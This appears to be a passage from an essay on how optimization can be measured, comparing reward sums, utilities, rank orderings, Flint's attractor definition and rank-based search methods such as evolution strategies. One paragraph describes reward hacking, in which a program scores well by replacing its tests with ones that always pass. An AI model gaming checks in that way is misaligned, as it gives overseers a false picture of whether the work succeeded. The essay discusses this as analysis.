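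An example from Bowling and colleagues shows that constraints cause similar trouble. Suppose the builder wants as much expected tidiness as possible, provided that the expected score for quietness isn't negative. A thorough program scores 1 for tidiness and −1 for quietness. A silent program scores 0 for tidiness and 1 for quietness.

| Option | Expected tidiness | Expected quietness |
|---|---|---|
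| Thorough program | 1 | −1 |
| Coin toss between thorough and silent | 0.5 | 0 |
| Thorough program, mixed equally with silent | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coin toss, mixed equally with silent | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The coin toss ranks above the thorough program, which is too loud. When each is mixed equally with the silent program, both mixtures are quiet enough, and the one with the thorough program ranks higher because it is tidier. This reversal violates the independence axiom, which every ranking by the expected sum of a single reward satisfies.

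Skalse and Abate also examine risk aversion. Someone may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 points to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the second averages 5.5. If all the points come in one step, the designer can express this preference by assigning a lower reward to the 11 points. When points accumulate over several steps, a cautious person values another point less the more she already has, and a Markov reward can't depend on her running total. Skalse and Abate also consider modal goals, which concern what an agent could have done, such as requiring that a robot always be able to return to its starting state. Markov rewards typically can't express these goals either.

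These results limit Bagiński's conclusion. Measuring optimization amounts to reward maximization if one averages state values over chance and adds them up over time, as he does. An observer who ranks rockets by their median results does neither, but she still compares how far up the ordering the rockets get.

### Reward and utility

Bagiński credits Altair with pointing out to him the difference between maximizing reward and maximizing utility, but doesn't explain it. The most likely difference is that rewards arrive at every step and are added up, whereas a utility is assigned to an outcome as a whole. On this reading, maximizing Bagiński's discounted sum of bits is a form of reward maximization. Altair's view that later states make earlier ones irrelevant is closer to assigning a utility only to the final state.

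The LessWrong post *Utility versus Reward function* precisely distinguishes reward functions from utility functions. A reward function gives a number to each history of actions and observations, and the agent receives that number. A utility function gives a number to each complete world. The agent can make worlds with higher utility more likely, but it never receives any utility.

When the number of steps is fixed, one can convert rewards into utilities, or utilities into rewards, without changing the ranking of policies. Adding up the rewards along each world's history gives its utility. To convert utilities into rewards, one chooses a default policy and rewards each step by how much it changes the expected utility, assuming the agent follows the default policy from then on. These rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial expected utility, which is the same for all policies.

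Suppose a robot is tidying a room, and only a tidy room at the end of the day has any utility. If the default is to stop working, the robot gets its reward when it puts away the last item. If the default is to carry on tidying, it gets most of the reward as soon as success becomes likely. The choice of default changes when the rewards arrive but not which of two robots ranks higher. By contrast, changing the reference distribution behind a score in bits can reverse the ranking.

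The conversion can fail if the history never ends. Suppose a robot has a utility of 1 if it never breaks a particular vase and 0 if it ever does. If the default policy would certainly break the vase eventually, the expected utility is 0 after every finite number of hours, so every reward is 0. The rewards therefore add up to 0 even if the robot never breaks the vase and its utility is 1.

Choosing a careful default policy helps only partly, because the resulting penalty for breaking the vase has to grow as 1/γ^t to offset the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for breaking the vase after 100 hours must be about 38,000 times the penalty for breaking it at the start. No bounded rewards with a fixed discount factor can express this goal, because they make sufficiently late accidents almost irrelevant. The post concludes that utilities are most useful when we know which outcomes are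 ideal, and rewards when we know which local moves are best.

### Criterion or training signal

So far, a reward has been a number someone uses to judge behavior. In reinforcement learning, a training program also uses it to change the agent. Abel and colleagues distinguish between using reward to define the task and using it as "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn the task efficiently. Their results concern only reward's role in defining the task.

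A reward can help a robot learn even if it is a poor measure of what its builder wants. Suppose the robot rarely finishes tidying by accident and so learns slowly. The builder can add a bonus when it approaches an item on the floor and deduct points when it moves away. A common method assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the robot moves from s to s′. Over an endless history with bounded Φ, the discounted sum of these terms is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The extra rewards therefore change the total for every policy starting from s₀ by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. They can speed up learning considerably, but they don't mean that it is good for the robot to be near an item on the floor.

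Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, thinks this second role is more fundamental. He objects that most practitioners read a reward as a statement of how good an outcome is, such as having all the trash put away. In his view, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". When a robot is rewarded for picking up trash, training strengthens the computations it used to recognize the trash, move toward it and put it away.

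Turner concludes that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake, and that a reward function isn't best understood as a kind of utility function, which expresses how good outcomes are. *Utility ≠ Reward* likewise distinguishes a reinforcement learning agent's reward signal from the agent's own "utility function".

Neither conclusion refutes Bagiński, because the robots he ranks don't have to learn from the bits. He uses reward only as a criterion. Bowling and colleagues also use it this way, both when the agent holds the goals and when a designer holds them and may observe more than the agent does. Someone who measures a robot is in the designer's position.

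But Turner's distinction does mean that a robot with the highest expected sum of bits need not represent those bits internally or have them as its goal. A crater can have a high sum too. Training a robot on bits also doesn't guarantee that it will pursue them.

*Two notions of a goal*, a reply to Turner, draws two distinctions, one between target states and success metrics and the other between learning and choosing actions. An agent whose training stops before people start using it still chooses actions but no longer learns from the results. Humans do both at once, and we acquire most of our target states from feedback instead of being born with them. The builder can keep adding up bits after the robot's training has ended, but they are then only a criterion, since nothing uses them to change the robot.

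*Reward Function Design* describes a further gap in systems that plan ahead. Many of them judge a plan by a learned value function rather than the actual reward. Training brings the learned function close to the expected return in familiar situations, but the two can diverge in unfamiliar ones. Suppose the builder trains his robot in a flat where everything belongs in a red box, then moves it to another flat where the red box is for rubbish. The robot may rate a plan highly that throws away the owner's shoes, even though the result is near the bottom of the state ordering.

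The post also discusses a different failure, in which the reward itself is wrong. A program that earns points for passing tests can get a high score by replacing the tests with ones that always succeed. Switching from rewards to an ordering would not help, because if the designer ranks states by how many tests pass, the program that cheats still reaches the top of the ordering.

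## What can an ordering do without fixed state values?

Bagiński's argument is about comparing agents. The ordinal definition is also meant to cover systems that contain no agent, and some practical search methods choose between options by rank alone, even when chance affects the results. These uses don't need fixed state values, though most need something else instead.

### Systems without an agent

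Bagiński accepts that gases move up an ordering by entropy as they mix. For example, suppose a box contains 100 gas molecules, each in the left or the right half. A state ranks higher the more evenly the molecules are divided. All 100 start on the left, so the first state is tied for worst and scores 0 bits. Once the gas has mixed, each molecule is equally likely to be in either half. If the reference distribution treats all 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements as equally likely, the mixed gas scores about 1.1 bits on average, the same as an arrangement drawn at random.

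Now suppose a pump moves all the molecules back to the left, and the ordering ranks states by the number of molecules on that side. The final state scores 100 bits. Both systems rise in their orderings, so the definition counts both as optimizing. We can tell only from the reference distribution that the gas has drifted into a typical arrangement, while the pump has produced one arrangement out of about 10³⁰.

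Alex Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* (2020) treats such cases differently. An optimizing system tends to move from any state in a large set, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even when something disturbs it on the way. The system includes whatever does the optimizing, so a building site and its builders count as one system.

Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting an estimate to reduce an error. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still converges on the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong result. A ball in a valley also counts as optimizing, since it rolls to the bottom even after a push. So does a tree, which keeps growing toward its full size after losing a branch, though it can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is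 optimized. A satellite doesn't count, because after a push it stays in a new orbit instead of returning to the old one.

Instead of state values, this definition needs a target set (an ordering with only two ranks), a range of disturbances, and a way to compare the sizes of sets. The bottle cap gets a positive score under Altair's counterfactual measure, but it is not an optimizing system under this definition. Its basin and target are both the set of states with the water inside the bottle, so the target is no smaller than the basin.

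The universe as a whole is harder to classify. It drifts toward states of maximum entropy, which are only some of its possible states. Because these states fill almost the entire basin, Flint says the universe is either not an optimizing system or an extremely weak one. By this standard the box of gas barely qualifies either, since 96% of its arrangements have between 40 and 60 molecules on each side. Judging that a set is "almost the entire basin" requires counting or measuring states. If all states in the basin are equally likely, a target that fills a fraction f of it scores −log₂ f bits. Flint contrasts his emphasis on robustness with Yudkowsky's emphasis on improbability, but requiring the target to be small relative to the basin reintroduces much of the improbability.

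A time horizon also comes back, because any sealed system eventually runs out of power and decays. Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or asking only whether the system approaches its target up to some time T.

A reviewer on LessWrong pointed out that Flint had described what mathematicians call an attractor, and that the condition about disturbances is redundant. A system moves to the target from any state in the basin, so it will still do so after a disturbance that leaves it in the basin. The reviewer also objected that a system either reaches a target set or doesn't, whereas improbability comes in degrees. Flint's example of a person earning money has no natural target, because a bank balance can always be higher.

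One can restore the degrees without adding values by applying the definition once for each rank, with all states at least that good as the target. *Robust Constraint*, an unfinished web essay, uses this equivalence between a graded ordering and a family of yes-or-no targets. Under its central definition, a set of conditions robustly constrains a system if every state possible after t steps ranks at least as high as some grade p. Several states may be possible, but they have no probabilities. By this test, agent 1's rocket design guarantees that at least a few samples come back, while agent 2's guarantees nothing because it can lose them all.

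This comparison of agents under chance uses neither state values nor a reference distribution. It amounts to judging each design by its worst possible result, so a failure that happens once in a billion flights counts as much as one that happens every other flight.

The essay rejects Flint's definition as far too lenient because it includes a ball rolling downhill. Altair, who keeps optimization separate from agency, wants to include it.

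### Testing robustness and finding the optimizer

Flint also wants to say how robust a system is. A robot in the valley with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it, so Flint calls the valley with the robot more robust. But he notes that the robot adds new ways to fail, since one changed sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the top. Ranking the two systems overall therefore requires weighing the barriers that stop the ball when there is no robot against the sign changes that make the robot fail.

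Altair's *The optimization toolbox* proposes a test for the glider gun in the Game of Life. The test is to flip one cell at the start, run the board for 1,000 generations and count the gliders, then repeat this for every cell. A histogram of how many gliders each flip eliminates shows whether the gun fails gradually. Altair expects a sharp split, in which most flips either eliminate no gliders or leave almost none.

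Measuring the size of a loss requires a distance between ranks, but a simpler version of the test doesn't. One chooses a passing rank and reports the share of flips after which the final state still reaches it. If 9,800 of 10,000 flips pass, the share is 98%, and renumbering the ranks doesn't change it. This share counts a flip of any cell equally, so the test now weights disturbances instead of states. Equal weights seem natural on a board of identical cells, but not in a physical system. Altair doubts that one can compare a change in a particle's position with a change in its momentum, since the two have different units.

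Altair would find an optimizer in a similar way, by changing groups of cells and checking which changes destroy the optimization. The optimizer is in the cells whose changes destroy it, with some exceptions. Altering empty cells could create a pattern that flies across the board and destroys the gun, although those cells were never part of the gun. Some optimizers also have no particular location. If something destroyed all life in any one square mile of the Earth's surface, life from the surrounding area would fill it again, so he calls evolution a non-localized optimizer.

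This search needs only comparisons between final states and doesn't require recognizing an agent beforehand. Altair credits Flint's framework with this advantage in a comment on Demski's problem of removing an agent to find the baseline. The framework considers every trajectory the system could take, instead of detecting the optimizer, deleting it and measuring the difference. But averaging over those trajectories still requires deciding how much weight each gets.

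### Does every trajectory climb some ordering?

Suppose someone flips a coin 20 times and then ranks the resulting sequence above all others. Under this ordering the result scores 20 bits, the same as 20 heads would score if more heads ranked higher. In a continuous system, ranking the actual outcome first gives an infinite score. As with the copied orderings discussed earlier, if any ordering is allowed, almost every system counts as an optimizer. A commenter on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* makes the same point about people, who would always count as optimizing very hard for doing exactly what they are doing.

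Altair's answer, in his draft *Detecting optimization* (2023), starts from the coin. Every sequence of 20 fair flips is equally likely, yet 20 heads convince us that the coin isn't fair. He explains this with Bayes' theorem, which for two hypotheses says

odds after the evidence = odds before · (probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis / its probability under the second)

Suppose we give a prior probability of 1/1,000 to a coin always landing heads and 999/1,000 to it being fair. If we then see 20 heads in a row, the odds become about 1,050 to 1 that it always lands heads, because such a coin is certain to produce that result and a fair coin does so with probability 1/2²⁰.

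One can also imagine a coin made to produce exactly one irregular sequence, but there are about a million such coins, one for each possible sequence. If they equally share an initial probability of 1/1,000, the odds of the coin that fits against the fair coin are only 1 to 999, the same odds the whole group had before the flips. Altair concludes that an ordering copied from a random-looking outcome can be valid and still be a very unlikely explanation.

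He uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the outcome, to avoid relying on intuition about which outcomes look special. Shorter programs get higher initial probabilities. This measure also catches patterns that people might miss, such as flips that match the binary digits of π.

The draft claims that optimizing by any computable criterion will reduce complexity, but doesn't yet explain why. The explanation is simple when all states are equally likely strings of n bits. Suppose a state scores b bits under an ordering that takes k bits to describe. Then 2^(n − b) states rank at least as high. One can identify the state by describing the ordering and giving the state's place on the list of those states. This takes about k + n − b bits, which is about b − k fewer than writing out the state.

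| Result of 1,000 flips | Ordering | Score b | Description k | Saving b − k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 heads | More heads are better | 123 | 50 (assumed) | 73 |
| A typical sequence | This exact sequence is best | 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 0 |

As in Yudkowsky's test, the copied ordering saves nothing, despite its much higher score.

This answer brings back probabilities and description lengths. The chance hypothesis is a reference distribution, and the initial probabilities depend on program length. The lengths depend somewhat on the programming language, and no general procedure can compute the shortest length. But none of these numbers measures how good a state is, and nobody needs them to check whether a system has risen in an ordering given in advance.

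They do weaken Altair's comparison between bits of optimization and the length of an object. We can recognize an object before measuring it, but when nobody has supplied an ordering, we can't tell real optimization from the trivial kind without comparing the bits with the length of the ordering.

With few states, a single result can never pass this check. There are 24 ways to rank the rocket's four states without ties, so specifying one takes about 4.6 bits. If the states are equally likely, a perfect flight scores only 2 bits. Ten perfect flights score 20 bits, while the ordering still takes only about 4.6 because the engineer states it once.

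Flint requires a system to reach the same target from many starting points, which uses repetition in a similar way but without probabilities. He considers billiard balls that bounce around a table and come to rest. Even if we call their final arrangement the target, moving one ball while they are rolling leads to a different arrangement, so he concludes that the table is not an optimizing system.

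That conclusion seems to depend on the choice of target. Suppose a state includes the balls' speeds, and the target is the set of states in which every ball is at rest. This set is tiny compared with the basin, and the balls reach it after any ordinary push, so the table counts as optimizing for stillness. The requirement therefore excludes orderings copied from a single history but still allows many uninteresting ones.

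Altair doesn't expect the objection to cause much trouble in practice, because people who measure optimization already have a goal in mind. He also suggests checking whether a process pursues the same goal in other environments, and whether it contains sensors, controls and some representation of the criterion, though these checks suit robots better than craters.

### Keeping the best of several draws

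Suppose the builder of the tidying robot generates eight random arrangements of the room in a simulator and keeps the tidiest. He needs seven comparisons and no state values. The kept arrangement is in the top fraction u of all arrangements unless all eight fall outside that fraction, which has probability (1 − u)⁸. The kept arrangement therefore has an even chance of being in the top 8.3%.

By the earlier formula for the best of N tries, the arrangement the builder keeps scores about 3.92 bits on average under any continuous ordering. With eight equally likely ranks, the average falls to about 2.6 bits, since no result can score more than 3. We can use these numbers to score the procedure against a fixed reference distribution, but the builder doesn't use them to choose an arrangement.

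Choosing among designs is different, because each design has many possible results. Suppose the engineer flies each rocket design five times and prefers the one with the best single flight. Agent 1's design wins about 97% of the time, since it only has to bring everything home once. If she judges by the worst of the five flights instead, agent 2's design wins about 92% of the time. She still uses only ranks, but choosing whether to judge by the best or the worst flight expresses an attitude to risk.

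### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies are search algorithms that repeat this kind of selection. They keep a probability distribution over possible solutions, draw a sample from it, and shift the distribution toward the better draws. In *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011) derive a family of these algorithms in which only the ranks of the draws matter.

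In one version, suppose the engineer wants to tune a thruster. Her distribution is a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 10.

1. She draws eight settings and simulates a flight with each.
2. She ranks the flights and gives the best two settings, 58 and 62, a weight of 1/2 each. The others get 0.
3. She moves the mean toward the weighted average of 60. With a step size of 0.5, the new mean is 55.
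4. She updates the average squared setting in the same way, which reduces the standard deviation to 8.8.
5. She draws eight new settings from the new distribution and repeats the process.

Cubing the error that the simulator reports for each flight changes nothing, because the ranks stay the same. Ollivier and colleagues want this invariance so that good performance on one function carries over to all functions with the same ordering. An expected error lacks this invariance, and a few extreme values can dominate it. Earlier researchers often derived algorithms from expected values, then added ranks to make them more stable. Ollivier and colleagues start from ranks and recover a version of CMA-ES, a well-known evolution strategy.

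The weights are real numbers, however, and within each step the algorithm tries to increase their expected value. But the same setting can get different weights in different steps. Suppose higher settings work better in this range. When the draws have mean 50 and standard deviation 10, a setting of 60 beats 84% of them, so it is in the top quarter and gets the full weight. When the mean has risen to 70 with the same standard deviation, a setting of 60 beats only 16% of the draws and gets no weight.

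So the algorithm rebuilds the values at each step, using its own current distribution as the reference. These values can't serve as the rewards in a return. At the start of each step, the average weight over the current distribution is the same no matter how good the settings have become, so the sum of these averages would depend only on the number of steps.

Progress must therefore be measured another way. Ollivier and colleagues prove that if the algorithm gives equal weight to the best fraction q of the draws and none to the rest, the quantile at that level never gets worse. For example, with q = 1/2, the median improves over time. The proof assumes infinitely many draws and infinitely small steps. Akimoto and Ollivier, in *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (2012), extend the result to finite steps and give a result for large but finite samples.

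The ordering doesn't determine q, the fraction of draws to select. Selecting the better half is often too lenient, and on one standard test function with small samples, the search is fastest when q is about 0.27. When results depend on chance, q can also determine which solution the search selects.

Ollivier and colleagues show that the method works for noisy results if one treats the noise as part of what is ranked. Suppose the engineer starts by flying agents 1 and 2 equally often, a very large number of times. If she selects the best quarter of all flights, she gets exactly those that return all the samples, and all of them belong to agent 1. If she selects the best three quarters, about 66% belong to agent 2. As she repeats the selection, the algorithm settles on agent 1 in the first case and agent 2 in the second. Comparing the agents at quantile levels 0.75 and 0.25 gives the same two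 results. The method needs no fixed state values, but the choice of q determines how much risk she accepts.

### Ordering designs by simulation

Engineers who use "ordinal optimization" to mean a simulation method prefer ranks for a different reason. The book chapter *Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals* states it as "Order is easier than Value". Someone holding two boxes can usually tell which is heavier, even if the difference is slight, but would find it much harder to estimate how much each one weighs.

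The same is true of averages from noisy simulations. Suppose two designs differ by one unit in average performance, and the noise in a single run is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit.

| Runs per design | Typical error in each average | Chance of ranking the designs wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.3% |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.0004% |

Going from 10 to 40 runs only halves the error in the averages, but it makes a wrong ranking more than 3,000 times less likely.

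Lau and Ho (1997), in *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization*, combine this with the more modest goal of finding a "good enough" design, meaning one in the top few percent, rather than the single best. With N random draws from a very large set of designs, the chance that at least one is in the top fraction x is 1 − (1 − x)^N. For 1,000 draws, the chance of missing the top 5% is about 5 in 10²³. A design's rank doesn't measure how well it performs, and in a set of ten billion designs, even one in the top 1% can be 100 million places from the best.

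The next task is to choose from the 1,000 draws using noisy simulations, and the design that looks best often isn't the best. But Lau and Ho report that, even with a lot of noise, the chance that the 50 designs that look best include at least one of the true top 50 can be close to 1. This is partly because the target is so large that 50 designs picked at random would include at least one of the true top 50 about 93% of the time.

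That 93% depends only on counting. Once the engineer selects designs by simulated performance, the probability also depends on the amount of noise and on how far apart the designs' true performances are. Lau and Ho describe these gaps with a curve that plots the performance of all designs from best to worst. If many designs are nearly as good as the best, noise easily changes their order.

The distances come from the performance measure, which in their noisy problems is an expected value, such as the average time customers spend in a queueing system. The method therefore needs state values from the start and avoids only the work of estimating their averages precisely. To use it on her two rockets, the engineer would first have to decide how much each of the four outcomes is worth.
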